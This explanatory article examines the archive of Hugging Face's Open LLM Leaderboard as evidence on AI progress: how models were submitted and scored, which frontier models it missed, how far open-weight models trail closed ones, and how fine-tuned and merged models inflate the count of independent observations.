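# Public leaderboards as data on AI progress: the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard and its selection and coverage biases

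## What the Open LLM Leaderboard recorded

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download, opened it in 2023 and closed it on 13 March 2025. Its staff put models through the same tests on the company's own computers and published the scores. They tested more than 11,000 models, according to *OpenEvals*, the page of the team that ran the board. Researchers now use the archive to estimate how fast language models improved in those two years, and how much of the gain came from bigger training runs rather than better methods.

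The leaderboard covered only open-weight language models. A language model predicts how a text continues, using parameters, often billions of numbers, that are set during training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model. The developer of a proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the parameters private and lets people use the model only through the developer's own service.

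Most models on the leaderboard were built from other models. A developer makes a base model by pretraining, which means training on a very large body of general text. A fine-tuned model is a base model that others have trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make it behave as a chat assistant. A merged model combines the parameters of existing models, usually with no further training. Fine-tuned and merged models are called derivatives. They cost far less to make than a base model, which is a major reason the archive is so large.

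### Why Hugging Face built it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of language models have long announced new models with a list of benchmark scores. In 2023, a team at Hugging Face tried to reproduce and compare several of these lists and found it nearly impossible. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which Hugging Face published a year later, reports that developers gave scores without the code that produced them and mostly picked the prompts and settings that made their own model look best. The team decided to run the models itself, giving each one the same questions in the same order.

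The leaderboard tested models with an evaluation harness, software that poses test questions to a model and scores the answers. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) describes the board as "just a wrapper" around an open-source harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. A harness can get an answer from a model in two ways. It can pick whichever of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, or it can let the model write text and compare that text with the correct answer.

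Choices of this kind can change scores substantially, as an early case on the board showed. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on the board's version of the MMLU test than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran three public implementations of the test, all of them valid, on the same models. The largest LLaMA model scored 63.7% when it had to write the letter of the right answer, 63.6% when the software compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 48.8% under the board's harness, which compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original implementation, and Hugging Face held back new results while it re-ran every model.

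### Two versions of the board

Version 1 began with four tests and ended with six. ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from the humanities to the sciences. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. Winogrande requires working out which of two things a sentence refers to, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. Hugging Face's archived table for this version has 7,260 rows, slightly fewer than the 7,400 or 7,500 models the company said at the time had been evaluated.

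By the spring of 2024 the best models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, which left little room to tell them apart. Some newer models also showed signs of contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in a model's training data. Hugging Face named GSM8K and TruthfulQA as the worst affected, because both had ended up in datasets used for fine-tuning. The tests also contained errors, including MMLU questions with no right answer. So in June 2024 the company archived the old board and started version 2 with six new tests. The details below come from Hugging Face's *About* page for the board. "Examples shown" is the number of solved questions that the harness placed before each new one.

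| Test | What the model has to do | Form of answer | Examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obey explicit instructions, such as using a given keyword or format | Free text, which software checks against the instruction | 0 |
| BBH | Solve hard tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, from logical expressions to spotting sarcasm | Multiple choice, 2 to 19 options | 3 |
| MATH Level 5 | Solve the hardest problems in a set from high-school competitions | Free text, exact match | 4 |
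| GPQA | Answer expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Multiple choice, 4 options | 0 |
| MuSR | Reason through murder mysteries, object placements and team allocations of about 1,000 words | Multiple choice, 2 to 5 options | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer a harder, cleaned-up successor to MMLU | Multiple choice, 10 options | 5 |

Version 2 ranked models by the average of six scores, each normalised so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. It ran for about nine months, until its maintainers judged that the tests no longer measured what new models could do. It listed 4,576 models when it closed, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis based on the archive.

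### From submission to public record

One ordinary model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi, shows how a row was added to the leaderboard. An account named 1-800-LLMs uploaded the fine-tuned model, which has 14.8 billion parameters, on 3 February 2025. It entered the leaderboard's queue three days later.

To get that far, a model had to run in a stable release of *transformers*, Hugging Face's software library. Hugging Face's *FAQ* for version 2 explains that the company did not want strangers' code running on its cluster. The submitter chose which revision of the model to test, at what numerical precision, and whether to wrap the questions in a chat template, the layout used in training chat models. The board then recorded the model's status and the submitter's name in a public request file.

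The person who submitted a model need not have been its maker. In a forum thread on version 1, *Queue is currently very slow*, one developer complained of being unable to submit a new model because someone else had submitted eleven of the developer's older ones within a week. The developer could not prevent this without changing the licence. A model's presence in the archive therefore means that somebody was curious about it or wanted it ranked. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* listed public recognition among the things the board offered developers.

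Submitted models waited for spare capacity on Hugging Face's research cluster. Version 1 mostly evaluated them in order of arrival, and the queue could fill up with near-identical models because some users submitted many variants at once. Version 2 evaluated the models with the most votes first. Anyone with a Hugging Face account could vote for a waiting model, and submitting a model counted as one vote for it. Hugging Face also gave priority to models from developers on its "maintainer's choice" list, which included those it considered trustworthy or useful, from Meta and Google to individual users.

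Of the 19 models from the Chinese company 01.AI in the version 2 table, 15 have the same submission date, 12 June 2024. This is consistent with Hugging Face's statement that it added models from the list to the new leaderboard before adding others.

When a model's turn came, the harness ran all six tests on it. Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi scored 58.3 on IFEval, 49.3 on BBH, 33.3 on MATH Level 5, 15.0 on GPQA, 14.4 on MuSR and 47.4 on MMLU-Pro, for an average of 36.3. All six tests are in English, so they did not measure whether the extra training had improved the model's Hindi.

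A failed run produced no scores. The model disappeared from the queues, and only its request file showed what had happened. A successful run left three public records: the request file, a file of aggregate scores, and a "details" dataset with the test items and the model's output on each. Hugging Face's *FAQ* for version 1 describes these records, and version 2 kept them in much the same form. The details dataset for the Hindi model has about 43,200 rows.

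Kearns calls the published results immutable and says this guarded against selective reporting, since a developer could not test a model and then hide a bad score. "Immutable" is slightly too strong, because a developer with a new revision could ask the maintainers to remove the old result before resubmitting, and could also have a model renamed. But by default bad scores stayed up, and the table still includes scores for models that their makers have since deleted from the site.

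### What is in the table, and what is not

Most research starts from the summary table, with one row per evaluation. The version 2 table that Hugging Face published has these fields:

- name, exact revision, numerical precision and weight type, the last of which separates complete models from add-ons to an existing one
- architecture (64 kinds), number of parameters, and whether the model is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word
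- type (pretrained, fine-tuned, chat, merged and so on), a separate mark for merged models, the base model, and the number of steps of derivation from that base
- licence, number of "likes" from users of the site, whether the model is still available there, and whether its developer is on the official list
- whether the run used a chat template, and the estimated CO₂ emissions of the evaluation
- the raw and the normalised score on each test, and the average
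- the date of upload and the date of submission
- a flag for models that users had reported, for instance for training on test questions or for copying another model without credit

The version 1 table is less detailed. It has a single date, rounds parameter counts to whole billions, and has no field for the base model.

Each row is one evaluation, so the number of rows somewhat overstates the number of distinct models. The leaderboard allowed the same model to appear at two precisions or in two revisions. Some repeats also appear under different names. T-VisStar-v0.1 and T-VisStar-7B-v0.1, for example, come from the same account and have identical scores on all six tests to the last decimal place, yet one is labeled "chat" and the other "fine-tuned". The lineage fields can also be wrong. The entry for Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi lists the model as its own base, with zero derivation steps, while the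 entry for a second Hindi model from the same account correctly lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

The most serious gap for anyone studying progress is that neither table has the amount of training data or the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. Researchers usually estimate compute with a rule of thumb,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

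where a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens thus took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The archive supplies the 7 billion. The 2 trillion has to come from the developer's own papers, if the developer disclosed it, and for a derivative one must also trace the base model and add whatever the later training cost.

This shrinks the usable data a good deal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, needed both an MMLU-Pro score and a compute estimate for each model to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They had 809 models, from October 2022 to March 2025. That is less than a fifth of the number in the version 2 table, and some of the 809 are proprietary and cannot have come from the board.

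### Why researchers use it anyway

The leaderboard's data has no close substitute. Kearns considered the version 2 archive "almost certainly the largest public database" of language model evaluations in 2025, with models from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Comparing hundreds of models using scores from published papers is less reliable because, as the LLaMA episode showed, two scores with the same label can differ by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the model. Scores within one version of the leaderboard mostly avoid this problem, because one team ran the evaluations with the same harness on the same cluster.

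The archive also contains many mediocre and poor models. Developers rarely publish results for such models, but researchers need them to study what makes models better.

The item-level outputs may be the most valuable part, since researchers can use them to calculate results that the summary scores leave out. For example, the table gives a single score for BBH, which combines quite different tasks. Kearns used the raw outputs to compute accuracy separately for 19 of those tasks, and could then examine which abilities rise together across models and which merely follow from size. Of the 4,576 models, 181 had incomplete results, and Kearns dropped these models after finding no link between the gaps and a model's size, date or overall score. The details datasets also vary in length. Most of those that Hugging Face lists for version 2 have 43,000 to 48,000 rows, but one has 9,400 and another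 80,900, so researchers who use them should check that the models answered the same questions.

### The recorded population and the target population

The archive's recorded population consists of the models that someone chose to submit, that Hugging Face's software could load, and that got through the queue and the tests without a failure. Researchers usually want to learn about a different group, the target population, and there are at least three candidates for it.

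One is the best models in existence at a given date. The highest score among them is the frontier. The archive can give a frontier for the open-weight models on the board, but it excludes proprietary models because Hugging Face could not run them on its own cluster and their developers could change them without notice.

Another is all language models, or all open-weight ones. For this purpose the archive is a sample, but nobody drew it at random.

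The third is the models that people use. Hugging Face said in 2024 that many of the models it had evaluated, including some at the top of the ranking, saw little use. The table doesn't record use, and "likes" are a crude substitute, but they show how much a model's score and its use can differ. QWEN-14B-B100, a derivative from early 2025, has an average of 41.9 and no likes, while Yi-34B, a base model from 2023, has an average of 22.4 and 1,293 likes. A plain average over the table counts both models equally.

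How much the mismatch matters depends on whether the models that got in differ from those that did not. Write π for the chance that a given model enters the archive and Y for its score. A standard result from survey statistics then gives the error in the archive's average:

average in the archive − average in the target population = Cov(π, Y) / mean of π.

The covariance, Cov(π, Y), is positive when better models are more likely to enter the archive. As an invented example, suppose half of all models score 20 and half score 40. If the weaker models have a 10% chance of entering and the stronger ones 30%, the average score in the archive will be 35, while the average across all models is 30. The formula does not include the number of models, so an archive ten times as large would still be off by five points.

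Selection bias is a little less of a problem for trends than for levels, because a constant bias may not distort a trend. If both groups improve by ten points over the following year and their chances of entry stay the same, the archive average rises from 35 to 45. The trend is then correct, even though both levels are wrong. But if the weaker models' chance also rises to 30%, perhaps because many newcomers start submitting everything they make, the average rises only from 35 to 40, which is half the real improvement. Other changes in who gets in can show progress where there was none. The leaderboard's bias could easily have changed, because the mix of submitters was free to vary from month to month and Hugging Face replaced the queueing rule in June 2024.

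This affects one of the first trends anyone drew from the archive. Hugging Face reported that models had become smaller over the course of version 1 while their scores rose, and called it great news for the field. The rise in scores at a given size could well reflect better methods, though contamination is the obvious alternative explanation. The fall in size is harder to interpret, because developers in general may have turned to smaller models, or the board may have drawn more hobbyists, who can only afford to work on small ones.

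## Models missing from the board

Some models could not get onto the leaderboard regardless of demand. Hugging Face did not test proprietary models, struggled to test the largest open-weight ones, and accepted no new models after 13 March 2025. These gaps matter more than one would expect from the number of missing models, because those missing are mostly frontier models.

### Proprietary models and very large ones

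Hugging Face left out proprietary models partly because their developers could change them without notice. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, an interview with the board's lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, points out that nobody can then reliably reproduce a score. For example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined scale for results from many benchmarks, and the June 2023 version scores 121.8. The error ranges overlap, so the decline may not be real, but a table with a single row for "GPT-4" would not have shown that the two versions scored differently.

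Large open-weight models were missing because computing capacity was limited. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters, came out in December 2024. In the board's forum thread *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, a user, T145, asked why it was not in the list. A maintainer answered that the cluster was full and evaluations were going slowly.

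That explains a delay, but the model never appeared on the leaderboard. The largest models in the data that Kearns used have just over 140 billion parameters, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is missing too. Both were probably left out because of their size. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek V3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors has 0.64 terabytes of graphics memory. Hugging Face would have had to use several such servers for one model while hundreds of small ones waited to be evaluated.

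These were among the best open-weight models of their time. DeepSeek V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scores 129.4 in the version released a month earlier. So the archive's best score at the end of 2024 understates even the open-weight frontier. It is safer to read that score as the best among models with up to about 140 billion parameters.

### Why the board closed

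According to Kearns, the maintainers stopped taking submissions because their tests did not assess the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models. Reasoning models are trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Four of the six tests were multiple choice, and for these the harness compared the probabilities of the listed answers without letting the model write anything, so a reasoning model could not reason first. None of the six tests required agentic ability, which means carrying out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program.

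The board closed just as reasoning models were spreading and many Chinese companies were turning to open releases, so its archive is missing almost all of these models. *2025*, a review of the year in language models (Willison, 2025), dates the start of reasoning models to OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and reports that nearly every other major lab had since adopted the approach. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, two months before the board closed, and other Chinese companies then increased their open releases. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before.

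OpenAI's models show roughly how much a trend misses by stopping in March 2025. Scores on Epoch's index rose by only about 3 points in the 20 months between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scores 147.3, another 18 points higher. The comparison slightly understates the progress GPT-4o represented, because OpenAI designed it to be cheaper than GPT-4 as well as better. Even so, a line extended through the earlier models would have been far too low within weeks of the leaderboard's closure.

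No other leaderboard continued the series. The day after the closure, a post by burtenshaw on Hugging Face's site recommended several alternatives, including Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the judgments of people who use them, and GAIA, which tests agents. One reader complained that the alternatives only covered the big providers' models and left independent developers nowhere to test their own. The alternatives also use different tests, so nobody can add their scores directly to the archive. The difference in tests has grown since then. By mid-2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), developers judged their flagship models mainly on long agentic tasks.

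### Filling the gaps from other sources

Researchers who want to study the whole field have to add data from other sources. Mertens and colleagues identify three gaps in the leaderboard: it has no scores for proprietary models, none for several of the largest open-weight models, and no figures for the amount of training or fine-tuning data. They added data to address these gaps, but each kind of addition has its own drawbacks.

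For MMLU-Pro, their main test, they added scores for 87 models from TIGER-Lab, which created the test and keeps its own leaderboard. Some of these scores come from runs with five solved examples before each question, as on Hugging Face's board. Developers reported the rest themselves. Mertens and colleagues concede that self-reported results are "not ideal", and the LLaMA episode of 2023 suggests how large the discrepancies can be. Even runs that use five examples may still differ in whether a model can write out its reasoning before answering, which Hugging Face's multiple-choice version did not allow.

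Errors of this kind do more harm because they are spread unevenly over the data. The scores for every proprietary model come from outside the board, and these models include the best and most expensively trained ones. If the outside scores are a few points too high, an analysis will attribute those points to larger training runs or to the companies' skill.

Mertens and colleagues took scores for 11 models on a second test, MATH Level 5, from Epoch AI. Hugging Face showed each model four worked solutions before testing it, while Epoch AI showed none. Without examples, a model may lose marks merely for formatting its answer incorrectly, so the Epoch AI scores could be too low by comparison. This has a limited effect on the study, which uses MATH Level 5 only to check its MMLU-Pro results.

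The most uncertain data that Mertens and colleagues added cover only 16 models. Developers of large proprietary models rarely disclose parameter counts or training tokens, so for these models they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. The compute formula multiplies those two numbers, so their errors multiply too. If each estimate is twice the true figure, the compute estimate is four times the true value.

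They put the training compute of GPT-4.5, the best model in their dataset, at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is nearly 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their earliest period. Epoch AI's table lists 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, both of which came out after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI marks these figures as speculative too, and a later model need not use more compute than an earlier one. Still, eight times Grok 4's compute looks high. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of the estimate, compute at the frontier would have grown about 500-fold instead.

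Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models, leaving 793, and still found that larger training runs were the main source of progress at the frontier. This is good evidence that the finding does not depend on LifeArchitect.AI's numbers. It can't show that the finding holds for the large proprietary models, because the rerun leaves them out again.

The missing data sizes took a lot of work to find but are less doubtful. Mertens and colleagues searched model pages and release papers by hand and found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the models on Hugging Face's board. For a derivative, they used the base model's count and added the fine-tuning data if the developer had disclosed it, which most had not. Where both figures were available, including the fine-tuning data made no difference to the results.

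### When a missing frontier changes the slope

A researcher who uses only the archive will get the level of the frontier wrong. Their estimate of the pace of progress may still be right, depending on the lag, which is the time since the best proprietary models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now.

Suppose the best proprietary model starts at 100 points and gains one point a month, reaching 124 after two years. If open-weight models always trail by 12 months, they go from 88 to 112. A board that lists only open-weight models would then understate the best score by 12 points throughout, but it would still show the correct rate of one point a month.

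Now suppose the lag shrinks from 12 months to 6 over the same period. The open-weight models still start at 88, but they end at 118. They have gained 30 points, so the open series shows 30 months of progress in 24 and overstates the pace by 25%. If the lag instead grows from 6 months to 12, they go from 94 to 112, and the series understates the pace by 25%. In general,

months of progress shown = length of the window + lag at the start − lag at the end.

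Only a change in the lag affects the estimated pace, and the effect is larger over a short window. If the lag changed by three months, the estimated pace would be off by a third over the nine months of version 2, and by 14% over the roughly 21 months from summer 2023 to the closure.

If open-weight models trail the frontier by a constant lag, their trend matches the frontier's slope only while the frontier advances steadily. When the frontier speeds up, open-weight models continue to show the older, slower pace until the lag has passed. A trend drawn from open-weight models in December 2024 would have shown none of the jump that began with o1 three months earlier.

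The two slopes can differ a lot. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Someone with data only on open models would overstate the pace of closed models by about 41%. This difference can't last, because Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind, and at these rates they would overtake closed ones in less than a year.

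An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a vendor blog post, tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on 18 measures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months, but the lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while it grew moderately on most other measures. Estimating progress from open-weight models alone would therefore give roughly the right pace overall, but one far too fast for coding and too slow for much of the rest.

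### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind proprietary models on 3 December 2026, the date in Doubleword's title. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because its scale stays the same over time, while the tests in the firm's Intelligence Index change between versions. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high.

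The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model followed. The lag will drop again with the next strong release, so its size depends a good deal on when it is measured. Lags on the day of release have also varied. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175.

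Epoch AI avoided the timing problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index.

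The 5% rule favors open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind on those scores when it came out. But the error ranges overlap widely, so Kimi may well count as level with Gemini under the 5% rule. The rule also tends to shorten the lag for models with few test results, because their scores are less certain. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. That figure is fairer to compare with Raschka's, which made no allowance for uncertainty.

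A model's ranking also depends on the index. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 at launch on the same firm's Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Both methods probably understate the lag. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that companies may have better unreleased models. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared about 110 results on eight private and nine public benchmarks and found that the lag was about four months longer on the private ones. The Hugging Face board used only public tests, so the lag on private benchmarks may be a better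 guide to how far its models really trailed.

The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures it with a version of Epoch's index for hacking and other computer security tasks. In separate security tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a proprietary model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, but only one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which the lag was also longer than Epoch's general average.

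| Source | What it measured | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
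| Barry | Computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Computer security | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in earlier internal tests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated in July 2026 that the general lag had fallen from a disputed 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, but Epoch AI's averages rose from three months to four.

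Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones conflict for the years the leaderboard ran. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, finds that the lag was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, a model nearly ten months older. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was narrowest around DeepSeek R1, one month later. Both could be right, since one release can cut the lag by months and R1 was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count. But the indexes also give conflicting results for V3 itself, which was ahead of the latest GPT-4o on Epoch's index.

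Neither DeepSeek model is in the archive, so even an agreed figure for how far open-weight models trailed the frontier would not show how far the board's best models did. The board's lag probably grew from mid-2024, when the best open-weight models started to become too large to run on Hugging Face's cluster. If the lag grew by three months while version 2 was running, the best scores in the archive rose at only two thirds of the frontier's pace.

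## The large share of fine-tuned and merged models

Hugging Face's cluster could not handle the largest open-weight models, but users submitted thousands of small ones. About nine in ten of these were derivatives, many from the same few base models. The 4,576 entries in the version 2 archive therefore provide far fewer than 4,576 independent pieces of evidence about how good language models were.

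### How to make an entry without pretraining

Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, 1/20,000 of the number needed to pretrain it on 2 trillion tokens. One rented graphics processor can do the fine-tuning in about a day.

Merging is cheaper still because it needs no training. The simplest merge of two models, A and B, is a weighted average:

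merged value = w × value in A + (1 − w) × value in B.

Software applies this to every parameter. With w = 0.6, a parameter that is 0.30 in A and 0.15 in B becomes 0.24. Merging two 7-billion-parameter models takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications and additions, so a laptop spends more time reading the files than on the arithmetic. Both models normally have to derive from the same base model, because otherwise the parameter at a given position serves a different function in each and the average is meaningless.

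Other methods start from the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model. Suppose the parameter was 0.10 in the base, so fine-tuning raised it by 0.20 in A and by 0.05 in B. Task Arithmetic can add both changes to the base, which gives 0.35. TIES-Merging first discards small changes and those that go in the opposite direction to the majority.

Merging public models at random improves scores little. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four small Llama and Qwen models, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged 2 to 12 of these at a time. They tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks, about half of which had also been on the leaderboard. One merging method, Task Arithmetic, reliably beat the base model once it combined enough versions, but the average gain was generally under 1%. Another,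 TIES-Merging, stayed close to the base model's scores.

Merged models did very well on the leaderboard, probably in part because people who wanted a high rank could start from the strongest fine-tuned models, try many combinations and submit the best. Twelve models can be combined into 4,083 different merges, even if every model in a merge gets equal weight.

A merged model can also be merged again. For example, *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes supermario_v1, a merge of NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus, which both derive from Beagle14-7B. The board had no result for Turdus, so the paper gave Beagle14-7B's scores instead. Hugging Face found that some models near the top of version 1 had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. In version 2, the longest recorded chain had eight steps in Hugging Face's November 2024 copy of the table and ten by January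 2025. The actual chains may well be longer, since the lineage fields contain many errors.

### What the archive consists of

The table's type column, which has seven labels, is a poor basis for counting fine-tuned and merged models. The version 1 archive from Hugging Face lists the model Bianca-7b once as fine-tuned and once as a merge. In version 2, a user reported in the forum thread *Incorrect hide filters on some models* that quite a few models with the type "merge" were also marked as not merged, and vice versa. This user had chosen the right type when submitting a model and still got the contradictory mark.

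Counts by developer are more informative. Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) examined 2,742 models with common architectures and attributed 341 of them (12%) to "official providers", meaning established companies, research groups and community organisations. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the table from June 2026 and kept 1,981 models of American or Chinese origin, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were community derivatives. It classified each derivative by its base model's origin, not its maker's, so these counts exclude the many derivatives of models from the French company Mistral.

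Fewer than 10% of entries represent a new pretraining run, because official releases include chat versions such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta made by training its own base model further.

The 770 entries that Mertens and colleagues traced to 211 base models come to an average of 3.6 per base.

### Why 770 entries are not 770 observations

Between 23 and 25 January 2025, the user prithivMLmods uploaded seven models whose names begin with Calcium-Opus-14B. They take up eight rows in Hugging Face's table because one is listed at two precisions. All eight rows show about 14.8 billion parameters, and their MMLU-Pro scores range only from 46.1 to 48.4. Someone studying how well models of this size performed in early 2025 learns little more from the eight rows than from one.

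Survey statisticians have a standard correction for related observations, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of entries in each family, where a family is a base model and its derivatives. The correlation ρ measures how alike the scores within a family are. It is 0 if two members are no more alike than any two entries in the table, and 1 if all members of a family score the same. Dividing the total number of entries by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated entries that would give an equally precise average.

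For 770 entries on 211 bases, the average number of entries per base, m, is 3.65. If the correlation between sibling models, ρ, is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2.65 × 0.8 = 3.12, and the effective sample size is about 247. Error margins should be 1.77 times as wide as they would be if the entries were independent. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and a real analysis would need to measure ρ. With ρ at 0.5 the effective sample size would be 331, and with ρ at 1 it would be 211.

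This calculation assumes families of equal size, which is far from true. For unequal families, m becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the total number of entries. Jin and colleagues linked 287 follow-up models to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If one of the 211 families had 287 members and the others shared the remaining 483 entries equally, m would be 108, and the effective sample size for a plain average would fall to about nine. One family would supply 37% of the entries, so anything peculiar to Llama 3 would shift the average.

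How much fine-tuned and merged models distort a regression depends on the variable. Training compute hardly varies among models from the same family, because nearly all of it went into the shared pretraining, so adding more of these models reveals little about the effect of compute. Their upload dates do vary, so they seem to add more information about change over time, but those dates can be misleading.

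### Popular bases and late dates

A plain average reflects which base models people liked to adapt. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues found 287 follow-ups to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (90%) and 33 to Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. At 3 billion parameters, they found 55 follow-ups to the Llama model and 207 (79%) to its Qwen counterpart. If these follow-ups were pooled to study the effect of size, the result would partly reflect differences between Meta's and Alibaba's models.

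The average can also move over time merely because submitters switch from one company's base models to another's.

Derivatives also have later dates than the pretraining they depend on. For example, a Princeton research group uploaded five versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in May and July 2024, each trained with a different method. Their average scores range from 16.1 to 17.6. They have 2024 dates in the table, but Mistral pretrained the underlying model in 2023.

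Dating derivatives by when they were uploaded, rather than by when their base model came out, can make progress look too slow. Suppose a base model scores 30 in January. In December, a new base model scores 40, and hobbyists upload nine derivatives of the old one, each scoring 31. The average score for December is 31.9, only 1.9 points higher than in January, although the best base model's score rose by 10.

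Fine-tuned and merged models can also distort a record of the best score to date. If a new base model raises the best score by ten points and its derivatives add a point a month for the next six months, the record keeps rising even though nobody has pretrained a better model. A regression that includes compute and date will attribute the later gains to algorithmic progress, because scores rose while the recorded compute stayed the same. That is correct if the gains came from better fine-tuning methods, but not if they came from more people trying or from training for the tests.

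### What people submitted and what they downloaded

Hugging Face noted in 2024 that the most used models on version 1 were usually new base models, along with some good chat models such as Cohere's Command R+. Use, as measured by downloads, is highly concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers downloads from Hugging Face's site from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per model per day. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The 2,875 models that made the top 200 in at least one week accounted for 49.6%. Hugging Face's 2026 review attributes the same 49.6% to the 200 most downloaded models, which appears to be a misreading of this result.

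The figures include image generators and other models that the leaderboard did not cover. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, four of the ten most downloaded were text-only language models. Two were DeepSeek R1 and V3, which never appeared on the leaderboard. The other two were compressed copies of very small Llama and Qwen models.

The derivatives on the leaderboard are a poor sample even of the derivatives that people use. Submitters were mostly trying to raise scores, whereas compressed copies, which are also derivatives, store each parameter with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, with a small loss of quality. One account that mainly republishes models in this form, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of the downloads for models created in that year.

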